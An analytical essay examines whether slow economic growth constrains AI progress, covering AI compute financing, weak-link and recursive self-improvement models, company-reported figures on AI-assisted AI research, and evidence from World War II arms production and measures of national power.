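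Epoch AI doubts that finance will be the immediate limit. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure. Investors have since lent nearly $50 billion for the chips and buildings. Broadcom, a supplier, promised to cover part of any losses on most of the lending for chips. Investors lent $4.5 billion without that promise, but charged 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on the largest protected portion.

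This is good evidence that lenders will finance a fast-growing AI company, but weaker evidence that they will keep doing so in a slump. Broadcom and Google, which backs the rent on the data centres, both profit from the same AI boom. If AI revenue disappointed, their businesses would suffer just as lenders called on their guarantees. Google's parent already spent $9.1 billion more than it took in during the third quarter, partly because of a European fine and a large inventory bill.

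AI companies' revenue is still small compared with the investment. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $47 billion in May 2026 and OpenAI's at more than $25 billion in February. Both figures are unaudited, and annualised revenue usually means a recent month's sales multiplied by 12. Together, the two companies' revenues equal about a tenth of the four firms' planned spending for the year. The comparison leaves out other AI sales, such as cloud services and AI features in office software. But adding all cloud revenue would count some money twice, because AI companies pay cloud providers out of their own revenue.

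Equipment also lasts longer than a year, so customers don't have to cover its whole cost at once. Alphabet says servers and networking equipment make up about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure and last about six years. The rest goes on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. If the same split applies to all four firms and their data centres last 20 years, the roughly $730 billion they spend in 2026 will depreciate by about $90 billion a year. If they spend as much every year, annual depreciation will reach about $550 billion by the sixth year, not counting electricity, staff or profit.

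That is about 1.6 percent of today's US GDP. Customers could pay this without producing more. Employers spend roughly half of GDP on wages and benefits, so if AI let them cut that bill by 3 percent, the saving would cover the cost of the wear. Slow growth in customers' output therefore wouldn't make the present level of investment unaffordable. Customers who found AI useful but couldn't use it to cut other costs would have less to spend on it.

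Suppose the four firms' capital spending rises to $1 trillion in 2027, which Fitzgerald thinks likely, and stays there. Suppose also that their customers' output grows slowly, so the firms' operating cash grows by 6 percent a year from the 2026 pace of about $660 billion. That is roughly as fast as US GDP is growing before adjustment for inflation. The firms would need about $300 billion from outside investors in 2027 and a little less each year after that, until their own cash covered the full $1 trillion by 2033. The outside money would total about $1.1 trillion, plus interest and dividends. At the 2026 rate of bond issuance, they could raise it in about four years.

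They couldn't keep increasing their spending by 84 percent a year for long. With GDP growing at the same 6 percent, their investment would pass a tenth of US GDP within three years and equal all of it in about seven. Using world GDP instead would add only two or three years. Well before then, the investment would have to raise output a great deal, or its growth would have to slow. BIS's *Financing the AI boom* (2026) warns that even the existing boom depends on AI firms meeting high earnings expectations. Falling AI prices could make those expectations harder to meet if customers' total spending on AI fell as a result.

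Finance is therefore the strongest support for step 4 of the argument for gradual change. As long as the build-out depends on outside customers and lenders, a slow economy limits how much they can pay. Compute could still grow faster than the economy, because a constant budget buys more of it every year if chip performance per dollar keeps improving, and a government could keep spending after private investors stopped.

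### Slow productivity and slow expansion

Advanced chips and memory are poor examples of the Baumol effect, because productivity in making them has grown very fast for decades. They are scarce because demand has risen faster than companies can build plants. An industry can therefore hold back AI for several years without being one of the sectors whose slow productivity growth pulls down measured growth in the long run.

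AI needs data centres, so it depends directly on construction, a sector where American productivity has risen very little for decades. Data centres also need electricity supply and government permitting, which are slow to expand too. House building, by contrast, supplies almost nothing to data centres and competes with them for workers, so a weak housing market makes data centres easier to build.

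Chip and data-centre construction needs schools and child care mainly because it still employs people. Restaurants and concert halls supply almost nothing that a chip plant or data centre needs. Hospitals also sell little to data centres, but they are large potential customers for AI. If they don't buy it, AI companies will have to get more of the money to repay their lenders from other sources.

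## Bottlenecks inside AI research

An AI company with all the chips it wanted would still have to work out how to build a better model. Its researchers choose an idea, write code to test it, run the experiment, judge the result and decide what to try next. If these tasks are complements, the slowest one limits how fast the research can go, so even unlimited help with the code does little for the research as a whole. This is the strongest argument that weak links limit AI capability as well as GDP, because AI research depends on experiments and good judgement, though not on services like live music, whose productivity grows slowly.

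A rough calculation shows how tight this limit could be. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. Suppose AI supplied unlimited free researchers while everything else, mainly computing, stayed the same. By the formula Jones used for unlimited software, research output would rise by only 19 percent if the elasticity of substitution between researchers and everything else were 0.3. With an elasticity of 0.5 it would rise by half, and with 0.8 it would be five times as high. Nobody knows which elasticity is right, and the paper describes a recent attempt to estimate how easily labour can replace computing in AI research as inconclusive.

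### Goods and ideas made from the same weak links

Jones and Tonetti have built a full model of an economy in which research has weak links too. It works as a loop:

1. Output comes from many tasks with an elasticity of 0.3, so every task is a weak link.
2. Machines take over a task once they can do it more cheaply than people.
3. A fixed share of output pays for research. The resulting ideas improve machines a lot and people a little.
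4. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research.

Research uses the same output as everything else, so automation speeds up the production of both goods and ideas. But ideas get harder to find. In the model, each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep ideas growing at the same rate.

The loop's strength depends on how much further output rises after an initial 1 percent rise, once the extra research and automation take effect. If the further rise is less than 1 percent, each round is smaller than the last and growth settles at a steady rate. If it is more than 1 percent, growth explodes.

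Jones and Tonetti based their slower simulation on US private business since 1950 and their faster one on the computer industry.

| | History continues | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement at a task, beyond people's | 3.6% | 9.5% |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Economic growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
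| Further rise in output after a 1% rise | 0.95% | 2.06% |
| Eventual result | growth slowly approaches 19% a year | infinite income around 2060 |

In the slower run, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth. The last row of the table is for the case where the share of tasks people do shrinks towards zero. If people must instead always do 3 percent of the tasks, growth in both runs eventually falls to a low rate, set by how quickly people improve at those tasks. In the slower run, though, the 3 percent requirement makes no visible difference for about 75 years.

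The simulation that gives the 2060 date starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the US economy's growth rate in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The fast run is therefore better read as a claim that an explosion would take about 40 years once machines everywhere began to improve as quickly as computers. The March 2026 draft is also preliminary, so its figures may change.

### Research in the model depends on GDP

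Dominic Coey accepts Jones and Tonetti's work as a way of measuring past automation but doubts that it tells us much about AI. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) points out that their model has only one stock of ideas, which improves every kind of machine, so it can't represent AI researchers using AI to build better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

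How research is funded in the model matters just as much for step 4 of the argument for gradual change. Research spending is a fixed share of GDP, so it can never grow faster than GDP. That assumes much of what step 4 is supposed to establish. AI companies don't fit the assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at the leading companies double or triple each year, and AI compute has also grown much faster than GDP. Even in Jones and Tonetti's slower run, machines get about 4 percent better at their tasks each year while the economy grows by 2 percent.

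Coey also suggests changes to the model. Companies would presumably direct research at the tasks that hold them back, since that pays best, and AI might make it easier for scientists to find and combine earlier ideas. He would also add digital workers as a third kind of input, but this changes less than it seems to, because Jones and Tonetti already let machines replace people completely at any task where machines are cheaper. Digital workers would speed up growth mainly if they could do tasks that the model leaves to people, or if companies could add them faster than ordinary machines. Coey hasn't built a model with these changes, which he admits is much harder than suggesting them.

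The blogger Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour. This is overstated, because scarce energy could also be a weak link. But Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes if machines can eventually do every task, and the dispute is mostly about when that will happen. The blogger expects general-purpose robots around 2030, while Jones and Tonetti think some tasks, such as rewiring an old building, will probably need people for several decades.

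### Three loops with different delays

AI research may be easier to automate than the economy as a whole. It involves fewer kinds of task, and its product is software, which a company can copy as soon as it works. AI companies can also record their researchers' work and use it to train AI. Making AI chips is harder to automate, so *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops.

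| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates, this loop alone | Chance with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and other software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Many months to put designs into production | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Builds and runs more chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | 80% | 90% |

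The percentages are the authors' own judgements. They apply only after AI has taken over all the work in a loop, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

The judgements depend on what happens when research inputs double. If AI software then becomes more than twice as good, the next doubling comes sooner and progress accelerates. Davidson and colleagues cite a central estimate of 1.2 doublings of software quality for each doubling of thinking work, but the range runs from 0.4 to 3.6. Historically, computing per dollar has doubled about five times for each doubling of chip research inputs. That figure overstates what AI could do through thinking alone, since those inputs included laboratories and equipment. Chip production scores highest because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many factories.

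The software loop depends least on the rest of the economy, because it can run on chips that a company already has. Better chip designs need factories to adopt them. Chip production is part of the industrial loop, so shortages of power, materials and machinery affect it most directly. If the software loop is too weak to accelerate by itself, the other two could still speed up AI, but over years instead of months.

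### Does the software loop sustain itself yet?

Davidson and colleagues ask what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, ask whether the loop is already strong enough for progress to accelerate without more human researchers or computing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Their calculation has three parts:

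1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. They infer that 1 percent more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1 percent more efficient. (An algorithm is 1 percent more efficient if it needs about 1 percent less computing to train an equally capable model.)
2. A 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.
3. A more capable model then adds to research effort, by an amount that nobody has measured well.

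For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must increase research effort by about 15 percent. That increase makes algorithms about 15 percent more efficient, which adds another point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. At that rate, each point leads to a little more than half a point of further improvement, so the effect fades. Staff would have needed to become about ten times as productive to reach the threshold.

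This result could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes people's work, which is only one part of research effort. If the true gain were twofold, research effort would have risen by only about 4 percent per point. But the 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and if all of the fourfold gain came with the last nine points, the loop has recently been at the threshold. The estimate of algorithmic progress matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. With the same growth in research effort, that would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, and 9 percent would exceed it.

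The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop does not yet sustain itself, and it provides little evidence about next year. Two of the economists work at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. In a METR note (2026), they write that they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What the AI companies report

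Much of the evidence on how AI affects AI research comes from the companies that sell it.

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task that Claude Mythos Preview can complete | At least 16 hours | METR |
| Capabilities index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8 | Up 16 points | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic |
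| Code merged per Anthropic engineer | Up about eightfold from 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic |
| Staff's estimate of their own productivity gain | About fourfold | Anthropic |
| Research decisions on which Claude did better than people | 50% for models from 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of research computing that runs coding AI | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, then estimates the length at which an AI succeeds half the time. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR warned that 16 hours was near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. The true figure for Mythos Preview could therefore be much higher, and a lower bound can't show whether progress has sped up.

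Epoch AI's index covers a wider range of abilities. The 16-point gain took less than 19 months, so capability has been rising quickly. Two models aren't enough to tell whether the pace changed between them, and the index can't separate the effect of AI researchers from that of more computing power.

Anthropic's figure of 26 percent comes from an index it introduced in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" when it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work is at least collaborative, but Claude isn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. The company based these findings on internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, it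 acknowledges that AI companies have no standard way to measure this and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

Even an accurate index would measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. If the 26 percent were 26 hours of a 100-hour project and Claude eliminated them, the company would finish only about 35 percent more projects in the same time. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with much of the remaining work, or smaller, because somebody has to check its work.

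Checking AI-written code already seems to be a bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. Under Amdahl's law, the steps that aren't sped up limit the overall gain, which may help explain why the amount of code has risen eightfold while staff report only a fourfold gain in productivity. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, since an AI can write many lines where a person would have written a few.

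The staff survey is hard to interpret too. METR (2026) reviewed the case in Anthropic's February risk report, which used an earlier staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge their own gains from AI. The later fourfold estimate may well have similar problems. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research.

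The figures on research decisions are the most relevant to the weak-links argument, because Jones cites choosing which hypothesis to test as an example of what people must still do. If Claude now makes better choices than researchers in nearly two cases out of three, judgement may not remain a weak link for long. But Anthropic was testing its own model, and choosing well between options is easier than thinking of a promising new direction.

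### Progress that stalls, or stays narrow

AI research can also accelerate for a while and then slow down, even if AI's research ability stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm with two necessary parts, each using half of the computing. If AI makes one part 100 times as efficient, total computing falls from 100 units to 50.5. Even a perfect version of that part could only double overall efficiency, so progress then stalls until AI can improve the other part. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes the related argument that adding more agents and computing to a problem brings more repetition and waste, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

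AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. A company can test a faster algorithm in minutes, while it may take years to learn whether a business strategy worked. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" abilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Their condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate depends only on the narrow abilities, so AI research could speed up enormously while GDP hardly responded.

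A narrow acceleration would contradict step 4 for software, and probably for mathematics and other fields where computers can check the answers. It wouldn't by itself produce a capable mining robot. Progress could spread if the narrow systems discovered, for example, how to build AI that learns new jobs from a few examples, but that isn't guaranteed.

### How a slow economy could still hold research back

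Slow GDP growth could most plausibly limit AI research by limiting the computing power available for it. Researchers need computing power to train models and to run the experiments that come first. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and that experiments used the rest.

Their figures also suggest that more than half of recent progress came from larger training runs. The computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, which adds about 10 points a year to the capabilities index. Algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which adds about 7. If training runs stopped growing, algorithms would have to become more than 13 times as efficient every year to keep up the present pace. AI would therefore have to make algorithmic progress about 2.4 times as fast before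 overall progress could accelerate.

A company could keep enlarging its training runs for a while by taking computing away from experiments. If OpenAI had put all its 2024 research computing into one final run, leaving none for experiments, the run could have been ten times larger. That would replace only about a year and a half of growth.

The limit would be even tighter if new algorithms work well only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. In the extreme case they describe, better algorithms eventually add nothing until the company has more computing power, so even much faster AI researchers would have to wait for more chips.

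Whether they would have to wait for GDP to grow depends on financing, as it does for the whole build-out. So far, revenue at the leading AI companies has about tripled each year.

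## Arms production in slow-growing wartime economies

An AI company can keep tripling its computing power only while customers and lenders keep funding it. A government at war can tax, borrow and ration, so it may be able to multiply one industry's output while the rest of the economy stagnates or shrinks. The Second World War is therefore a good test of step 4 of the argument for gradual change, the claim that productive capacity and power grow only about as fast as real GDP.

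The GDP figures in the table come from Harrison's *The economics of World War II* (1998). Raymond Goldsmith, a former US war-production official, published the munitions estimates in 1946, and Harrison reprinted them in *Resource mobilization for World War II* (1988). Both series are in billions of dollars, with all weapons valued at 1944 American prices and GDP at 1990 prices. The table therefore shows how fast each grew, but not what share of GDP went on munitions.

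| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Change, 1940–44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet munitions | 5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 14 | 16 | 3.2-fold |
| Soviet GDP | 417 | 359 | 274 | 305 | 362 | −13% |
| Japanese munitions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 6-fold |
| Japanese GDP | 192 | 196 | 197 | 194 | 189 | −2% |
| British munitions | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 3.1-fold |
| British GDP | 316 | 344 | 353 | 361 | 346 | +9% |
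| German munitions | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17 | 2.8-fold |
| German GDP | 387 | 412 | 417 | 426 | 437 | +13% |
| US munitions | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 38 | 42 | 28-fold |
| US GDP | 943 | 1,094 | 1,235 | 1,399 | 1,499 | +59% |

In all five countries, munitions output grew far more than GDP. The difference was clearest in the Soviet Union, where GDP fell by a third between 1940 and 1942 while munitions output more than doubled.

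The American case is weaker evidence against step 4. US GDP grew by about 12 percent a year, partly because the country entered the war with much idle capacity, and household consumption rose throughout the war. CEPR's *The economics of the Second World War* puts the rise in real GDP at 72 percent between 1940 and 1945. Still, weapons output grew much faster than GDP. Production of combat aircraft roughly tripled, from 24,900 in 1942 to 74,100 in 1944, while GDP grew by 21 percent.

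### The Soviet economy from 1940 to 1942

By 1942 Germany had occupied land that was home to more than a third of the prewar Soviet population. Harrison (1998), in *The Soviet Union*, reconstructed what happened to the rest of the economy from more than 250 output series for individual products, valued at prewar prices.

| Sector | Output, 1940–42 | Workers in 1940 (millions) | Workers in 1942 (millions) | Output per worker, 1940–42 |
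|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence industry | +269% | 1.8 | 2.7 | +134% |
| Civilian industry | −60% | 12.0 | 5.9 | −18% |
| Agriculture | −61% | 49.3 | 24.3 | −20% |
| Construction | −70% | 2.4 | 1.5 | −54% |
| Transport and communications | −47% | 4.0 | 2.4 | −11% |

GDP includes weapons and soldiers' services, so the fall of a third in Soviet GDP understates the decline in the rest of the economy. Output outside the defence industry and the armed forces fell by more than half. Yet the Soviet Union built about 24,700 tanks and self-propelled guns in 1942, compared with 2,800 in 1940.

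Soviet wartime prices moved much as they do under the Baumol effect. By 1943, mass production had made weapons about 40 percent cheaper than before the war. Food on the markets where peasants sold their surplus cost ten times as much, mainly because it was scarce. Officials calculated that defence's share of national output at current prices rose from 19 percent in 1940 to 38 percent in 1942. At prewar prices, the 1942 share was 57 percent. Measuring the war effort by its share of current spending would therefore miss much of the increase in weapons.

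By 1944 Soviet arms output had risen steeply, although the economy was smaller than before the war. The increase was 2.5-fold according to official statistics, 3.2-fold by Goldsmith's estimate and about fourfold when Harrison weighted physical output by prewar prices.

### Where the extra weapons came from

A simple identity separates growth from diversion:

military output = GDP × military share of GDP.

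Between 1940 and 1942, the military share of Soviet GDP rose about 3.5-fold while GDP fell to 66 percent of its 1940 level, which implies a 2.3-fold rise in military output. In the United States, the military share rose roughly twentyfold by 1944, so shifting production to the military contributed much more to military output than the 59 percent growth in GDP.

| Military share of national income | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
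|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1% | 2% | 11% | 31% | 42% | 42% |
| Britain | 15% | 44% | 53% | 52% | 55% | 53% |
| Soviet Union (prewar prices) | no figure | 17% | 28% | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Germany | 23% | 40% | 52% | 64% | 70% | no figure |
| Japan | 22% | 22% | 27% | 33% | 43% | 76% |

Few of the people who worked for the Soviet war effort worked in arms factories. Others made steel, drove trains or grew food for soldiers. Harrison used an input-output table to count everyone who supplied the armed forces directly or indirectly. These workers and the soldiers made up 16 percent of the working population in 1940 and 52 percent in 1942.

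Governments moved these resources partly by restricting their other uses. The United States halted civilian car production in February 1942, which freed the car plants for war work. Britain controlled where people worked and who received raw materials and machinery. The Soviet state requisitioned food from the countryside and rationed it in the towns, often at levels too low to live on.

Guaranteed purchases also helped by making it safer for manufacturers to expand, as they do for chip makers today. By mid-1942 the US government had issued war contracts worth more than the country's entire output in 1941.

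The type of contract also affected costs. Germany's aircraft makers had worked under cost-plus contracts, which repay a firm's costs and add a profit. In 1937 the government switched to fixed prices, so a firm that cut its costs could keep the savings. Scherner and Streb studied six firms in *New doubts arising from the annual audits of the German aircraft producers* and concluded that the crucial policy changes came before the war. They attribute the later growth in output to learning and continued investment, and doubt that Albert Speer, the armaments minister from 1942, caused a sudden surge in production.

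### What the factories learned

Moving workers into arms plants explains less than half of the Soviet increase in arms production. The defence industry had about 60 percent more workers in 1944 than in 1940, but each produced three times as much. Some of the increase per worker came from longer hours. In engineering and metalworking, for which Harrison has figures on hours, output rose 2.9-fold per worker and 2.1-fold per hour.

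In *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*, Harrison (2000) gives much of the credit to mass production. Soviet commanders accepted fewer types of weapon and less frequent improvements in return for larger numbers. One factory built about 15,000 Il-2 ground-attack aircraft, more than a tenth of all Soviet wartime aircraft. German officers wanted specialised weapons and kept changing the designs. In January 1944 German industry was still trying to make 42 types of aircraft, compared with 18 in the Soviet Union, even though the German government had decided in 1938 to concentrate on a few.

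Adding workers didn't always produce more weapons. Output per worker in German munitions plants fell by about a quarter between 1939 and 1941, while the government was greatly increasing their workforce and funding, and then more than doubled by 1944.

Economists have long used wartime factories as evidence of learning by doing, the tendency of producers to become more efficient as they gain experience. But orders and efficiency could also be correlated because governments give more orders to plants that are already improving. Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, tried to separate these explanations using newly digitised records of American aircraft production. He relied on changes in military strategy that shifted demand between types of aircraft. A sudden need for bombers, for example, raised orders at bomber plants for reasons unrelated to how well those plants were run.

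Ilzetzki measured total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour, equipment and other inputs used, and he counted output in aircraft rather than dollars. Extra orders raised productivity, mostly in plants already working close to their limits, which improved their methods, bought more parts from outside and reduced absenteeism. Plants with spare capacity could mostly meet new orders by using it. In his 2021 draft, he estimated that productivity rose by an average of 0.2 percent for each 1 percent rise in demand.

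At that rate, doubling a plant's orders would raise its productivity by about 15 percent, and a tenfold increase would raise it by about 58 percent. Most of the extra aircraft would still have required more workers, materials and machines. The estimate also compares production lines with one another, so it does not show what happened to manufacturing as a whole.

Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, finds that total factor productivity in American manufacturing fell by 3.7 percent a year between 1941 and 1944, or about a tenth in total. Wartime comparisons are difficult because factories were making such different products, but comparing the peacetime years 1941 and 1948 still shows a decline of 1.4 percent a year.

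In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, Field blames the decline mainly on sudden changes in what factories made. A firm had to stop making a familiar product, learn to make a weapon, and then switch back. Most of what workers learned applied only to that weapon, so it was of little use after the war. In *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, Rockoff calls the book persuasively argued, though its findings surprised him.

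Ilzetzki and Field can both be right. An aircraft plant could become more efficient as it built more bombers, while manufacturing as a whole lost more efficiency from converting factories and running short of materials than it gained. Similarly, in Harrison's figures for the Soviet Union, output per worker tripled in defence and fell in civilian industry.

Field's finding counts against the view that war makes economies more productive, but it doesn't support step 4. If he is right, the United States multiplied its munitions output 28-fold while its factories were, on average, producing less and less from the same inputs.

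### Rubber, American aid and Ukrainian drones

Governments could not divert materials to arms production if they didn't have them. By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all of the natural rubber supply of the United States, which could not produce its own. According to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, the shortage reduced productivity and military capability. Synthetic rubber could replace natural rubber, but the plants to make it took time to build.

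Soviet net imports, mostly American and British aid, equaled 5 percent of GDP in 1942 and 10 percent in 1943. The armed forces used 61 percent of GDP in both years, but in 1943 the Soviet economy itself had to supply only 51 percent of GDP. Aid therefore let the country keep fighting at the same intensity while moving some workers back to farms and civilian factories.

Ukraine's arms output has also grown much faster than its GDP. The economy shrank by nearly 30 percent in 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion, and grew by only about 5 percent in 2023 and 3 percent in 2024, according to official figures. Ukraine made few military drones before the invasion, but its officials put production in 2024 at about 2 million. The government has reason to publicize a high figure, and most of these drones are small and cheap.

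If small drones cost $500 each, 2 million would cost $1 billion, or roughly half a percent of Ukraine's GDP. Doubling production in a year would add about half a percentage point to measured growth, and less after subtracting imported parts. Long-range drones cost far more, so the actual total is higher, but GDP growth would still be a poor guide to how many drones the army was receiving.

Ukraine had foreign help. Other governments have paid for much of its civilian budget, which leaves more tax revenue for soldiers and weapons, and some have paid Ukrainian arms makers directly. Many of the motors, batteries and electronic parts come from China. Ukrainian assembly plants could expand very quickly because much larger industries abroad already made the components. A country that lost access to those industries would have to build its own first.

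### When there is nothing left to divert

A country can't devote all of its GDP to the military, because people have to eat and the arms industry needs civilian goods. If the most it can spare is 60 percent, a country that starts at 2 percent, as the United States did in 1940, can multiply military output thirtyfold by diverting resources from civilian use. The limit is about 3.5-fold for a country that starts at 17 percent, as the Soviet Union did. Once the military share reaches 60 percent, military output can grow only as fast as GDP.

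Harrison fitted an S-shaped curve to war production in several countries:

war production = k / (1 + e^(a + bt)).

Here t is time and b is negative, so output rises quickly at first and then levels off towards a ceiling, k. The curve fits the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain well, and also Britain in the First World War. In each case the ceiling is only 3 to 8 percent above the highest output the country reached. The curve fits Germany badly because German production rose gradually.

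Arms production levelled off partly because of what armies wanted. American factories built 38,500 tanks and self-propelled guns in 1943 but only 20,500 in 1944, while they built more combat aircraft than ever. The Soviet Union came much closer to a physical limit. By the end of 1942 it had taken so much from civilian industry that steel and fuel output had fallen as steeply as the output of consumer goods. Machinery was wearing out and nobody was replacing it. Millions starved. Harrison thinks mobilisation had gone far enough to threaten the whole economy with collapse, and that more aid and a recovery in civilian output were essential to the offensives of 1943.

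A self-supplying industrial loop would not face this limit, because its products would add to its capacity. Von Neumann's robots, for example, mine metal to make more robots. Tanks can't make steel, and an army that uses up its tanks needs new ones just to stay the same size. War economies also built factories and machinery, and all the major powers ended the war with more machine tools than they had before it, but most of the increase in weapons came from resources diverted from other uses.

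Wartime production is strong evidence that arms output can grow faster than GDP for four or five years, but weak evidence that it could do so for several decades.

### Why the larger economies still won

Harrison argues that economic size decided the Second World War in the end. Until about the start of 1942, Germany and Japan won victories over a richer coalition through surprise, speed and skilled armies. Those victories did not end the war, which gave the Allies time to use their larger economies. The Allies' combined GDP was twice that of the Axis powers in 1941 and 3.1 times as large in 1944. Between 1942 and 1944, the Allies built 2.6 times as many combat aircraft as the Axis and 4.7 times as many tanks and self-propelled guns.

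Devoting a large share of GDP to the war did not make up for having a small economy. Japan devoted 76 percent of its GDP to the war in 1944, but its GDP was about an eighth of America's. Italy never devoted more than 23 percent, and Harrison thinks a higher share would hardly have mattered.

A country's wealth per person mattered as well as the total size of its economy. *Why the Rich Won* (Harrison 2004) finds that prewar level of development explains most of the differences in how fully countries mobilised in the two world wars. In poor countries most people worked on farms that produced little beyond what their families ate, so the government couldn't move many of them into factories or the army without causing hunger. In 1940, 57 percent of Soviet workers were in farming, compared with about 6 percent in Britain.

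The Soviet Union is Harrison's main exception. In 1942 its GDP was two thirds of Germany's and the two countries devoted similar shares of GDP to the war, yet the Soviet Union built four times as many tanks and self-propelled guns and nearly twice as many combat aircraft. This was partly because of mass production and partly because the Soviet government spent 2.6 roubles on munitions for every rouble of military pay, while Germany spent slightly less on munitions than on pay. Even an accurate figure for military spending would have been a poor guide to the number of weapons on the Eastern Front.

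Harrison's argument is about the level of GDP, while step 4 is about its growth. A large economy has more steel, machinery and skilled workers to divert to weapons production, even in a year when its output doesn't grow. But it needs time to convert its industry. Germany gambled on winning before its enemies could do so, and the gamble succeeded against France in 1940.

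## How well GDP predicts national power

Total GDP is a fairly good guide to who won the Second World War, but it wrongly predicts that China would win the Opium Wars. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China's economy was still nearly twice the size of Britain's in 1870. By then Britain had beaten China twice, the second time with French help.

GDP can mislead as a measure of national power because people use it as a stand-in for three different things: the resources a government can tax, the country's industrial capacity and its level of technology.

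A government can't keep taxing away money that people need to live on. Suppose two countries each have a GDP of $100 billion, and bare necessities cost $800 per person per year. A country of 100 million people who earn $1,000 each has $20 billion left after necessities, while a country of 10 million people who earn $10,000 each has $92 billion left.

Industrial capacity can differ from GDP because so much spending goes on services. At market exchange rates the United States has a larger GDP than China, but China makes more than ten times as much steel. Technological capability can also differ from GDP. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit, although the political scientist Jennifer Lind (2024) estimates that its GDP never exceeded about 44 percent of America's. Several Gulf states earn high incomes from oil and gas but import their advanced weapons.

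GDP can even change when none of the three does. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, notes that Nigeria's GDP rose by 89 percent overnight in 2014, when statisticians updated the base year for their figures. No serious scholar would conclude that Nigeria had become almost twice as powerful, he writes, but several formulas for national power would imply it.

### Beckley's correction

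Michael Beckley's *The Power of Nations* (2018) argues that most measures of power are gross when they should be net. GDP and military spending don't subtract what a country pays to feed, police and protect its own people. A poor country with a huge population has to meet those costs before it can send an army abroad.

He makes the same complaint about the Composite Index of National Capability, which scholars of war have used for decades. A country's score is the average of its shares of six world totals: population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. Three of the six are counts of people, so poor but populous countries score highly. China has ranked above the United States on this index since the mid-1990s.

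Nobody has good records of these domestic costs for the past two centuries, so Beckley uses a simple proxy:

power = GDP × GDP per person.

This equals GDP squared divided by population. If two countries have the same GDP but one has four times as many people, the more populous country's score is a quarter of the other's.

China and Britain are one of his cases. The table applies the formula to Maddison's estimates.

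| | China's GDP as a multiple of Britain's | Britain's GDP per person as a multiple of China's | Britain's score as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 0.45 |
| 1850 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 1870 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 3.2 |

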